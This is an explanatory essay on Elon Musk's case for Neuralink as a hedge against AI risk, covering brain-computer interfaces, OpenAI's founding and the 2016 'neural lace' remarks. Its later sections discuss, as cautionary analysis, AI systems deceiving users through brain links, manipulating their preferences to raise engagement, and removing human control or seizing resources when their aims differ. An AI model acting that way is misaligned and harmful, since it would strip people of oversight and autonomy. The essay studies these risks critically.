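# Elon Musk's founding rationale for Neuralink as a hedge against AI risk

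## Brain implants, superintelligence and Musk's warnings before 2016

Neuralink is an American company that develops brain implants. Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded it in 2016 and early on gave two reasons for doing so. The first was that implants could help people with brain injuries. The second concerned artificial intelligence. Musk expected AI to overtake human ability, and he argued that people with a fast enough link between brain and computer could join with it instead of falling behind it or living under it. He was still giving the second reason in April 2026, when he testified in an Oakland courtroom that Neuralink's goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026).

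The argument joins a technology to a fear, and Musk had the fear well before he had the company.

### What a brain-computer interface does

A brain-computer interface (BCI; some sources say brain-machine interface) is a device that records or stimulates nerve cells so that a brain and a computer can exchange signals. Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and a neuron "fires" when it sends one. An electrode close to a firing neuron picks up the pulse. It has to be very close: about 50 millionths of a metre for a single cell, according to the blogger Tim Urban, who explained the field to lay readers in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a long essay of April 2017. Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery, but they register only a blurred sum over millions or billions of neurons. Fine needles in the brain tissue can pick out individual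 cells, but each needle covers a tiny spot and a surgeon has to open the skull to place it. (Urban interviewed Neuralink's founding team for the essay and came away a believer, so his forecasts deserve some discount. His description of the existing tools is less exposed to that.)

Software then has to work out what the pulses mean. The clearest case is cursor control. In a person with a spinal cord injury, the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, usually still works. Surgeons place a square array of 100 electrodes there, 4 millimetres on each side. Researchers then ask the person to try to move an arm in different directions. The arm stays still, but the neurons fire as if it were moving. An attempt to move right might register on 38 of the electrodes, and an attempt to move left on 41 others. After enough attempts, the software builds a statistical map from firing patterns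 to intended movements, which it uses to steer a cursor from new activity. This works even if nobody knows how the brain computes a movement. But the software recovers only an intention to move, which is much narrower than a thought in general.

Signals can also travel inward, since current from an electrode makes nearby neurons fire, but this direction is harder. Flip Sabes, a neuroscientist on Neuralink's founding team, told Urban that playing a recorded pattern back into the brain does not recreate it, because every neuron also responds to its neighbours and the current hits a jumble of cells at once. The researcher Anders Sandberg made the same judgement in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* on the ethics of brain implants. He added that if an implant for healthy people only supplies information, it has to be "a lot better than smartphones or computer screens".

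By 2016 doctors were already treating patients with implants that stimulate the nerves or brain. A cochlear implant turns sound into pulses on the auditory nerve. Most models had about 16 electrodes, far fewer than the roughly 3,500 needed for the full richness of hearing, but deaf users could still follow speech and hold conversations. Deep brain stimulation, which dates from the late 1980s, sends current through one or two wires deep in the brain to reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease or the severity of seizures. It carries no messages to or from the outside world. The 100-electrode arrays that record from the motor cortex were still a research tool. With them, paralysed volunteers moved cursors, and one woman picked up a mug of coffee and took a sip. All of these devices restored lost functions or eased symptoms, and none made a healthy person more capable.

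According to Musk, the obstacle was bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine, measured in bits per second. One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of 32 equally likely symbols therefore conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and someone who makes two such picks a second has a bandwidth of 10 bits per second. People who build implants often count electrodes or recorded neurons instead, but these counts are a loose proxy for bandwidth, since recording more neurons permits a higher rate without guaranteeing it.

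The counts were low. By Wait But Why's figures, no human brain had ever held more than a couple of hundred electrodes at once, enough to record about 500 neurons, while Neuralink's team talked of a million neurons for an interface that could change the world. Getting from 500 to a million takes about eleven doublings. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording had found that the record number of simultaneously recorded neurons doubled every 7.4 years, which puts the million some 80 years off. At the pace of computer chips, with a doubling every 18 months, it would take about 16. A hedge has to arrive before the thing it hedges against, so a great deal hangs on which of these curves applies. (At the far end lies a hypothetical whole-brain interface, in contact with nearly all neurons. Musk would take a name for such a high-capacity implant, "neural lace", from the novels of Iain M. Banks.)

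### Two dangers

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for worrying about it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Roughly, he argued that a machine that can improve its own thinking may do so repeatedly, until people face something much more capable than themselves whose goals they never managed to specify precisely. Bostrom called the difficulty of making such a machine do what its makers want the control problem. *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a critical reply, quotes his definition: "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do".

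This risk does not require malice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the example of a system that could do its task better by taking over physical resources people want for other purposes, and that would be very good at getting them. The critical reply is that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. It does not rule out such an outcome, so much of the disagreement is about probabilities.

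A commentary on Bostrom from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, compares the control problem with the problem of making sure that an AI project's engineers serve its sponsor's interests. Institutions have long experience with managing people in this way, but getting the finished AI to serve its makers is a new problem.

Even if engineers succeed and the AI reliably does what its owners want, those owners may be a single company or government. An AI that a few people control is a second, political danger, and it grows as engineers get better at controlling AI. The remedies for the two dangers can conflict. Giving many people advanced AI makes a monopoly less likely, but it also makes an accident more likely if nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. Limiting AI to a few careful people reduces the risk of an accident but makes a monopoly more likely.

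Musk often runs the two together. He told Urban that the risk was "either a small group of people monopolize AI power, or the AI goes rogue". That sentence at least lists them separately. In his 2026 testimony the line had blurred: according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it. There is something to this, since a company in a hurry for profit may skimp on safety. But a charity that cannot control its AI is in the same trouble as a corporation that cannot. (Musk later acknowledged on the stand that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.)

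### From warnings to OpenAI

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023), traces Musk's worry about AI to a 2012 meeting with Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed on Earth, and Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list of threats. Musk thought about it for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep watch on it.

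Musk's early concerns were about both AI itself and who would control it. At his birthday party in 2013, he argued with Google co-founder Larry Page, saying that AI systems might replace humans or drive them extinct. Page saw that as the next stage of evolution and called Musk a "specist", someone biased toward his own species. When Google moved to buy DeepMind at the end of that year, Musk tried to arrange financing to stop the deal and told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

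The date of the quarrel is uncertain. Musk said in court that it happened in 2015 and that OpenAI existed because of it. Isaacson describes many late-night conversations on the subject, so there may have been more than one quarrel, or the story may have been simplified over years of retelling. The trial did not settle the matter because, as O'Brien reported in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never considered the merits.

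Musk's public warnings began with AI itself. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a remark recalled in Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert 'neural laces' into our brains* (2016). On 24 October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* gives his answer at length. He was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control a demon with a pentagram and holy water, which "doesn't work out". The comparison is about the difficulty of controlling AI and does not address monopoly.

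Musk made the case for AI regulation to President Obama in May 2015. He later told Isaacson that he had concluded Obama understood but would not act. When Urban asked him that year whether he would ever join the effort to build superintelligent AI, Musk answered, "My honest opinion is that we shouldn't build it." He added that humanity was collectively going to win the Darwin Award.

By the end of 2015, Musk had co-founded OpenAI, a laboratory to build advanced AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own releases, and they help explain his move from warning about AI to building it. On 25 May 2015, the investor Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month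 later, Altman proposed a lab that would use general AI for "individual empowerment", calling this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk replied, "Agree on all." In 2017, he told Urban that his warnings had clearly had no effect, and so "we'll have to try to help develop it in a way that's good".

OpenAI was announced on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Musk later gave at least $38 million. The announcement said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and spread as broadly and evenly "as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the text the same day, has "as is possible safely". The word "safely", which OpenAI's own page no longer includes, limits how widely AI should be spread, and this is where the two dangers conflict.

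Musk was also less firmly opposed to a for-profit structure then than his later testimony suggests. Three weeks before OpenAI's launch, he told Altman in an email that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit was probably better. OpenAI (2024) published the email to support its side of the lawsuit, but the email is genuine and predates the dispute.

Within a month, on 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is hidden in the released email warned Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might make matters worse. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, explained that if AI advances suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open publication helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building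 AI, and Musk replied "Yup."

So the founders accepted in private that openness would not protect against an AI that nobody controls, but they still relied on a balance of power. In March, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply to a journalist saying that many AI agents of about equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check", and Musk approved it. Such a balance might restrain a bad actor, but it is much less clear that it would restrain the agents themselves. Musk was focused in these months on the risk of a monopoly. In February he had written that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

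OpenAI's founding statement does not mention brain implants. Shortly before, at Stanford in October 2015, Musk had listed "truly cyborg activity, like brain-computer interfaces" among the things that excited him about the next 20 years, according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk's Vision for the Future [Entire Talk]* (2015). He did not present the interfaces there as protection against AI. Isaacson writes that one of the later rationales for Neuralink was the idea of AI as an extension of the individual will.

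Musk feared machines that outthink people, but it is not obvious why that would lead him to build a brain implant, which does not, on the face of it, make such machines any safer or less likely. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* even argues that improving human brains would make machines overtake people sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. The article is discussing genetic engineering, and it still considers the trade-off good on balance.

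## June 2016: the neural lace proposal at the Code Conference

Musk proposed a neural lace on 1 June 2016 at the Code Conference, a gathering of technology executives in Rancho Palos Verdes, California. The journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg interviewed him on stage for more than an hour. The interview also covered reusable rockets, electric cars and competition with Google and Apple, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk shares views on tech, cars, and life during Code Conference*. Recode, the publication behind the conference, released a video but no transcript, according to Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)*, an anonymous compilation. Musk's words therefore come from reporters, whose versions differ slightly.

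### From house cat to third layer

Musk began by predicting that, at any rate of progress in AI, "we will be left behind by a lot". Trusted Reviews' *Elon Musk's maddest predictions* (2016) quotes him as saying that in the "benign situation", people would be so far below the AI in intelligence that "we'd be like a pet, or a house cat". He said he did not love that idea and asked what the solution was.

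Musk proposed adding a digital layer to the mind, the option that seemed "maybe the best" to him. In his simplified picture, the brain has a limbic system, which supplies drives, and a cortex, which thinks. The digital layer would sit above the cortex and work "symbiotically" with the rest of the person, as the cortex already does with the limbic system.

Musk thought part of this layer already existed. "We're already a cyborg," he said in the version printed in The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us to the role of a 'house cat'*, because everyone has a partial digital self made of emails, social media and the like. He said a phone gives its owner "superpowers", such as the ability to answer any question, hold a video call with anyone, or message millions of people at once. He reckoned this was more power than the US president had 20 years earlier.

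Musk argued that people were limited by how fast they could take in information and especially by how fast they could put it out, since nobody can type or talk nearly as fast as they can see. He said "you're no longer a house cat" if you have a high-bandwidth neural interface to your digital self.

Mossberg objected that this sounded like high-risk surgery. According to Hoffman's *Elon Musk Thinks A.I. Will Take Over*, Musk replied that surgery was one option but perhaps not the only one. He said neurons need a lot of energy and blood, so the veins and arteries already form "a road network to your neurons". The device might go in through the jugular vein, with no need for "chopping your skull off" (South China Morning Post, *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI*).

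Musk also said that he knew of no company working on such a thing, according to Nautilus' *Will This Neural Lace Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI*. "Somebody's gotta do it, I'm not saying I will," he said, and added that if nobody else did, he should probably do it. (Digital Trends has the same remark without the "probably".)

Late that Friday night he wrote on Twitter, this time without a "maybe", that creating a neural lace was "the thing that really matters for humanity to achieve symbiosis with machines". ScienceAlert reproduces the tweet, dated 4 June.

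Other speakers at the conference treated AI mainly as a business. Google's Sundar Pichai saw a "huge opportunity" and Amazon's Jeff Bezos thought a golden era might be near. But one attendee told Reuters that Musk's remarks had caught people's imagination and raised the question of whether someone who is part computer is still human (*Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Fortune, 2016). A more basic question is whether the implant would do what Musk wanted.

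### The lace in Banks's novels

Musk took the name from Banks's novels about the Culture, a civilisation of humans and machines. A Culture citizen's neural lace is a mesh that grows with the brain. Gizmodo's *Scientists Just Invented the Neural Lace* describes it as essentially a wireless brain-computer interface that can also make neurons release chemicals at a thought. The lace also serves as a backup. In *Surface Detail* (2010), the richest man in a society outside the Culture murders Lededje Y'breq, a woman indentured to him. She comes back because her lace has captured her personality. According to the Strange Horizons review, a Culture ship had given her the lace years before, and she did not know she had it.

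Musk knew the books well. He named SpaceX's first two drone ships after starships in *The Player of Games*, Inverse reported, and he later called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. This makes the name a little odd, because machines still run the Culture even though its people have neural laces.

*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, explains that these machines are the Minds, artificial intelligences far beyond any human, and that they govern the worlds where the Culture's citizens live. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) writes that a starship does not need the humans aboard, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Humans and machines get one vote each on any issue that anyone raises, but a supervisory machine usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as something closer to liaison officers.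 There is less scope for voting on a ship, though even the most arrogant craft "at least pretend to listen" when the guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

Banks wrote those notes before the novels in which the lace matters most. The Culture Wiki's *Neural lace* covers the device's appearances in *Excession* (1996) and several later books, and the Minds are in charge in those as well. Banks treated close links with machines as a fashion, not as something people needed to survive. In the notes, the Culture has passed through whole eras of heavy human-machine interfacing and has since gone back, probably for a while, to something more "classical".

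The character of the Minds keeps the humans safe. Banks supposes that AIs might well agree to further the aims of the civilisation that made them, and that their makers may be able to design the software with that in mind. Applied to Musk's worry, this means that somebody in the Culture's past solved the control problem, and the laces were an addition to that solution.

A novel isn't evidence about real implants, but it does show that people could consistently be imagined as having a superb brain interface and still depending completely on machines. Musk could reply that "pet" is unfair to the Culture's humans, who can leave whenever they like and lead long, enjoyable lives. A better reply is that his device differs from the fictional one. Banks's lace connects a person to AIs that remain separate beings, whereas Musk wanted the AI itself to be a layer of the person. That reply works only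 if an implant can make the AI part of the person.

### The mesh in the mice

Reporters soon pointed out that a kind of neural lace already existed. In June 2015, a team including the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber had described an injectable electronic mesh in *Nature Nanotechnology*, and Gizmodo had used Banks's term for it in a headline a year before Musk's interview.

The mesh is a fine net of soft polymer that carries metal wiring and tiny sensors. The researchers rolled it up, drew it into a syringe and injected it through a thin needle into the brains of mice, where it unfolded among the cells. Its main advantage is softness, because the brain shifts slightly inside the skull. A stiff electrode rubs against the tissue and causes scarring, while a mesh can move with the brain. The mice survived, Hoffman reports, and the researchers used the implants to monitor brain activity.

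That was a real advance in getting electrodes into a brain with little damage. But the team only recorded brain activity. They did not feed information from a computer into a mouse's brain or make a mouse more intelligent. Lieber hoped to "revolutionise our ability to interface with the brain", but he told the Smithsonian's magazine that "we have to walk before we can run", a remark that ScienceAlert repeated in its report on Musk.

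The mouse work did not support Musk's route through the bloodstream either, because Lieber's group went in through the skull. ScienceAlert conflated the two approaches. Blood in the jugular vein flows away from the brain, so a device released there would drift towards the heart unless a surgeon steered it upstream. The large vessels are also too far from most neurons for an electrode inside them to pick out single cells. The smallest vessels are close enough, but they are barely wider than a blood cell, and anything lodged in them would block the flow.

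### Would an implant get people out of the cat basket?

Musk's forecast that AI will leave people behind at "any rate" of progress has a small gap in its logic. If each year's gain is half the previous year's, progress never stops, yet the total never reaches twice the first year's gain. So the forecast holds only if progress does not level off somewhere around human ability. (In the same interview, Musk used the same form of argument for the idea that the world is a simulation, saying that at any rate of improvement, video games will eventually look like reality.) Some specialists rejected the forecast. Panagiotis Artemiadis of Arizona State University, who steers swarms of flying robots with a 128-electrode cap, doubted that AI would make humans irrelevant, according to Fulton Schools' *Elon Musk says humans must become cyborgs to stay relevant*. But AI has advanced so quickly since 2016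 that the gap in Musk's logic has not mattered much.

The step from being less intelligent to being a pet is shakier. People keep cats as pets, farm pigs, which are probably no less clever than cats, and poison rats, because they want different things from each animal. A much more intelligent AI may well be able to decide what happens to humans, but its decision would depend on its goals. Musk partly acknowledged this by presenting the house cat as the benign case. The comparison works best as a point about control, since a cat can have a good life and still have no say in whether its owner moves to another city.

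The gap in intelligence may not bring even that much power. Brilliant employees take orders from less intelligent managers every day, because the managers control the budget and the law backs them up. That offers some reassurance about machines a little smarter than people, but much less about the gap Musk had in mind, because no human institution has ever had to control an employee as far above its managers in intelligence as they are above a cat.

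If the gap really is the problem, an implant's effect on it depends on where the extra ability comes from. If the device improves the person's own brain by a fixed factor *k*, while AI ability doubles every *T* years, the old gap returns after *T* × log₂ *k* years. With a tenfold improvement and AI that doubles yearly, that takes about three years and four months. (Treating ability as a single number is crude, but the general result does not depend on the details.) An implant of this sort narrows the gap for a while, and needs constant upgrades to keep it from widening again.

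Musk's AI layer is meant to avoid this problem because the added ability belongs to the AI and grows as AI improves. The person and AI together could then keep up with any other AI. But the AI would do nearly all the thinking, while the person supplied some wishes. Like a cat that could tell its owner what it wants more quickly, the person might get what they want sooner but would be no more intelligent.

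Musk uses a picture of the brain to explain how people could avoid becoming the pets of a more intelligent digital layer. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet nobody would call the limbic system its pet, because much of the cortex's activity goes toward getting the food, sex and comfort that the limbic system drives people to seek. If a digital layer served the whole person in the same way, it would not matter that the person was less intelligent. But the analogy assumes that the layer would do so, which is what needs explaining. The cortex and limbic system evolved together in one body and die together, and a fast connection to the brain would not give a digital layer that shared history.

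### If the phone already counts

Musk claimed that people are already cyborgs. Business Insider India's *Elon Musk says humans are already cyborgs* (2016) contrasts this with the usual sense of the word, which covers people like Neil Harbisson, who has an antenna implanted in his head that lets him "hear" colours. In Musk's usage, relying on a device is enough. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had already worked out a careful version of this idea in *The Extended Mind* (1998).

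Clark and Chalmers' main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, hears of the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Everyone would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role in his life as the memory does in hers. Their rule is that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it shouldn't be excluded just because it happens outside.

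Clark and Chalmers do not count every handy object as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what it contains. They add, less confidently, that he must have consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past. A phone's contacts list probably meets these criteria. Musk's example of answering any question fits them less well, since most people weigh up a search result before they believe it, and Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would usually fail to meet them.

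One objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, as he might read a street sign, while Inga's memory just comes to her. Clark and Chalmers reply that this difference is shallow. If Otto and the notebook form one system, information passing between them moves within that system, much as it does within Inga's brain. They say the look and feel of retrieval should not decide what counts as a belief. They point to the robot in *The Terminator*, whose memories appear as text in its field of vision but are still its memories.

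The reply is a good one, but it is awkward for Neuralink. If it works, a phone can already be part of someone's mind, and moving the electronics into the skull does not make them any more a part of it. If it fails because direct access matters, an implant might cross a real line, but Musk can no longer claim that people are already cyborgs. He can keep both halves of his argument only by saying, as he did, that the implant adds speed. *The limits of a neural lace* (2017), a sceptical blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, raises a similar dilemma about the promise of moving thoughts in and out of the brain, which it calls "either common practice already or flat-out ridiculous", depending on what it means. The post makes an exception for medical use, since people who are conscious but almost wholly paralysed could expect to benefit from a lace.

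Speed could matter a great deal in practice. A notebook that took an hour to open would not be part of anyone's mind, and a fast enough interface might let people use digital tools in ways that phones do not allow. But speed does not determine whose interests the added layer would serve. Otto's notebook has no aims of its own, while an AI layer might. Musk also moved between linking people to their "digital self", which is largely a store of their own messages, and giving them an AI, which is a different thing. Clark and Chalmers were willing to extend the mind to other people, and suggested that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about what he likes to eat, but that waiter would still work for the restaurant, whose interests may differ from the customer's.

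## September 2016: the interview with Sam Altman and the claim to solve the control problem

At the Code Conference, Musk had offered the neural lace as a way for people to avoid becoming house cats. A few months later, he made the much larger claim to Sam Altman that if anyone who wanted a fast link to AI could have one, "then we solve the control problem as well". The control problem is how to get an AI more capable than its makers to do what they want.

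Altman was Musk's co-chair at OpenAI and the president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Y Combinator published the transcript on 15 September 2016 as *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). The conversation may date from June, since Altman calls OpenAI a "six-month-old company". The talk was friendly, and Altman did not challenge the claim about the control problem but asked how OpenAI was doing.

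### A forecast that was also a plan

Altman began by asking which problems a 22-year-old should work on. Musk put AI first and genetics second, and then added a high-bandwidth interface between the brain and what he now called the "digital tertiary self". He listed the interface separately from AI and connected the two only when Altman asked what a good future with AI would look like.

Musk began by saying that what he was about to describe was "not prescriptive" but "simply hopefully predictive", and he objected to people who thought he wanted it to happen. He then called it "the best of the available alternatives" he could come up with, and said somebody else might find a better one. This was a preference as well as a prediction, and he was already acting on it. By his own account, he and Altman had created OpenAI to spread AI technology, and he spent about half a day there most weeks.

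Musk probably meant that he would rather nobody built superintelligent AI, as he had told Tim Urban the year before, and that this was the least bad option if somebody was going to. That position is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than "we solve the control problem", because a least bad option can still be very dangerous.

Musk worried first that someone would use AI badly, or that a well-meaning owner would lose it to someone worse, such as an "evil dictator" or a foreign intelligence agency. He did not expect trouble from an AI with a will of its own "right off the bat". The risk of theft strengthens the usual case against monopoly, because it applies even to a monopolist with perfect intentions.

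Musk's remedy was for OpenAI to help with the "democratization" of AI, so that no company or small group controlled it, "combined with solving the high bandwidth interface to the cortex". He did not explain why democratization needed the interface. Presumably he thought that owning an AI does a person little good if they can hardly keep up with what it is doing.

### The argument in steps

Musk got through the argument in a couple of minutes. With the unstated parts filled in, it goes roughly like this:

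1. Advanced AI will be so powerful that anyone who controls it alone could dominate everyone else.
2. No sole owner is safe, since a bad one could misuse the AI and a good one could lose it to a thief.
3. So a great many people should have advanced AI.
4. People exchange information with computers too slowly to make proper use of it, and a high-bandwidth link to the cortex would fix this.
5. A person with such a link merges with the AI, and the two get along as well as the cortex and the limbic system do.
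6. If anyone who wants the link can have it, then "we are the AI, collectively".
7. Therefore nobody needs to fear an AI dictator, and people have solved the control problem.

The weak step is from 6 to 7, from "widely distributed" to "controlled". Step 6 is only about who has the AI, which doesn't determine what the AI will do. If a million people each have a copy of a program with the same dangerous flaw, the program is widely distributed but nobody controls it. The word "collectively" is a second difficulty, because human beings collectively make up all the world's armies, and that has never protected them from one another.

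Musk may have been using "control problem" loosely, to mean the question of who controls AI. He first used "evil dictator" for a human thief, and a few minutes later he talked about "some evil dictator AI", which could mean either a dictator's AI or an AI that is itself the dictator. But he said that the link would solve the control problem "as well", which sounds like a further benefit besides spreading power. His phrase "right off the bat" also suggests that he expected an AI with its own will later.

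*AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as a means of enhancing human intelligence, summarises Musk's reasoning as the more modest, standard argument that AI will make people obsolete unless they merge with it. That argument is close to what he said at the Code Conference and does not include a claim to solve the control problem.

### If everyone has one

Suppose first that AI stays obedient and the danger is other people. Distributing AI widely then has some advantages. People have less reason to steal what they already have, and anyone who tries to seize power with AI will face many others with similar tools. The brain-computer link also helps, because people can do little to check an attacker if they need a week to understand an attack that takes an hour.

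Whether this works depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If each person with advanced AI has a one-in-a-million chance per year of attempting something catastrophic, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 1 in 100,000 with ten such people, and about 63 per cent with a million (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000). This hardly matters if the others can reliably stop an attempt. But if the damage is done before anyone can respond, as it might be with an engineered virus, giving more people the technology makes a catastrophe more likely, however well most of them behave. Musk's argument depends on defence being easier, and he gave no reason to expect that. Faster brains would presumably help attackers as well as defenders.

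An implant also does not equalise computing power, so Ilya Sutskever's warning to the OpenAI founders about an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware still applies. In Musk's own example, a dictator steals the AI. Democratization would make the theft unnecessary, and a dictator with an implant and a warehouse full of chips would still be far stronger than a citizen with the same implant and a laptop.

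The link could also become a new monopoly, because whoever makes the implants and sends out their software updates has a channel into the customers' heads. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a 2021 essay by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, cites earlier work that treats BCIs as a risk factor for stable, worldwide totalitarianism. A government that could read or adjust its citizens' brains would have much less to fear from an uprising. For this danger, who runs the system matters at least as much as how many people are connected to it.

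Offering the implant to "anyone who wants it" would also put pressure on people who do not want brain surgery. Their neighbours would have a large advantage over them, and many would accept the implant only because they would be too disadvantaged without it.

### If the AI has aims of its own

A faster link lets a person tell an AI more about what they want, which helps if the AI misunderstands them. But the link does not determine what the AI is trying to achieve, which depends on how its makers trained it and what instructions it has. If the AI already understands the person but has a different goal, better communication gives it more information without making it more obedient.

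niplav puts this by saying that "merging" is mostly just faster interaction. A person can already rate an AI's behaviour or inspect its workings from a keyboard, and with an implant they would do the same things sooner. As with any fixed improvement to the person, AI progress soon cancels the gain. This is perhaps a little too quick. A driver who sees the road once a minute will crash, and one who sees it continuously probably won't, although the only difference is the rate of information. Speed could matter a lot while AI is close to human level. It is much less reassuring once the AI is far ahead, which was the situation that worried Musk.

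#### Who steers

niplav argues that if a person can overrule an AI whose aims differ from theirs, the AI has a reason to remove the person's influence, almost regardless of what it is trying to do, because the person is an obstacle. Merging is then safe only if the AI already shares the person's aims or does not pursue its goals as far as possible, and in either case the safety comes from something other than the merger.

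The link might also give the AI a means of deceiving people. People have long experience of being lied to in words and are moderately good at noticing it, but they have no practice at detecting deception in signals sent directly to their neurons. A link that could only read from the brain would avoid most of this risk, as niplav notes, but it is hard to see how a person could merge with an AI that could not send signals to their brain.

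None of this requires an AI that is plotting against anyone. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) considers an AI model that is connected to a BCI and trained to maximise something like speed or engagement. Such a model might learn to nudge its user's moods and choices in whatever direction improves the score. The user might not notice, or might invent reasons for the choices afterwards, and a device that both reads and stimulates the brain could gradually rewire it. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), describes a similar mechanism that needs no surgery. A social media algorithm that is rewarded for clicks can do better by changing its users' preferences, since people with predictable tastes are easier to feed. (He blames this for a good deal of political damage, which is harder to establish than the incentive.)

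This is awkward for Musk because a person and an AI can come to agree through the AI changing the person. Both the person and an outsider could have trouble telling whether this had happened. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025), which models several ways for people to keep up with AI, counts the authenticity of consent among the main risks of brain-machine interfaces.

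Musk's evidence that the layers would work well together was that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of their cortex or their limbic system. That evidence concerns people's preferences, but his plan depends on whether the new digital layer would keep the two older ones. Human brains give some mild grounds for concern, since people who decide their hunger is a nuisance take drugs to reduce it.

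#### Cutting out the slow part

Competition creates a problem even if every AI accepts having a human attached. While the AI is the weaker partner, a human and an AI can do better together than either can alone. But once the AI is better at most of the task, niplav argues, the human becomes the bottleneck, and human-AI teams may lose to AIs working alone.

Suppose a job needs nine hours of work from an AI and one hour from a person. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its share takes about five and a half minutes and the whole job takes 65, nearly all of it spent waiting for the person. A competitor who has the AI do the whole job finishes in six minutes. An implant that doubles the person's speed cuts the team's time to 35 minutes, which is still almost six times slower. The law could require a human in the loop, but then the law would be protecting people's place in the system, and it could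 do that without implants.

Mohseni (2026) works out a general version of this problem in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. "Mutualism" is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, and Mohseni asks how long people can expect to benefit from such a relationship with AI just because the AI needs them.

In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. AI makes resources *s* times as productive in human hands, so people need a share of only 1/*s* to be as well off as they were before AI. If *s* is 4, they need a quarter. Without human labour and infrastructure, the AI would be only a fraction *θ* as productive. An AI that cares nothing for people can either take everything and produce *θ*, or leave people their quarter, keep their help, and produce ¾. It therefore gains from sharing only while *θ* is below ¾ (assuming that a quarter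 is enough to keep the labour and infrastructure going). The AI's overall capability multiplies both options equally, so it doesn't affect the choice, which depends on how much the AI needs people.

Even when the AI no longer needs people at all, they can protect themselves if they can do enough damage. In the same example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce, and the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of that output as the AI produces more.

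After that, the outcome depends on alignment, the degree to which the AI's aims match people's. Mohseni gives the AI a payoff that puts weight *α* on human welfare and 1 − *α* on the AI's own goal. In the simplest case, a fully independent AI picks the division itself. The formulas then imply that it leaves people their quarter only if *α*/(1 − *α*) is at least *eκ*/4, where *κ* is the AI's output per unit of resources and *e* is about 2.72. This means *α* must be at least 0.73 when *κ* is 4 and at least 0.996 when *κ* is 400. The exact thresholds depend on the units, but in any units the requirement approaches perfect alignment as *κ* grows, as long as the AI's appetite for resources has no limit.

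A merger would have to change one of these quantities. It might keep *θ* low if the AI could not function without the brain attached to it, but engineers would have to build in that dependence, and a competitor could leave it out. Or it might raise *α*. Musk's phrase "we are the AI" in effect sets *α* to 1, since a person and an AI with identical preferences have nothing to bargain over. Musk wanted this result but did not say how an electrode would produce it.

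Spreading the technology makes this harder in one respect, because there are more versions in private hands to police. Mohseni also considers a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. The well-behaved variants last only while somebody reliably penalises the others by monitoring them, retiring them or taking business elsewhere.

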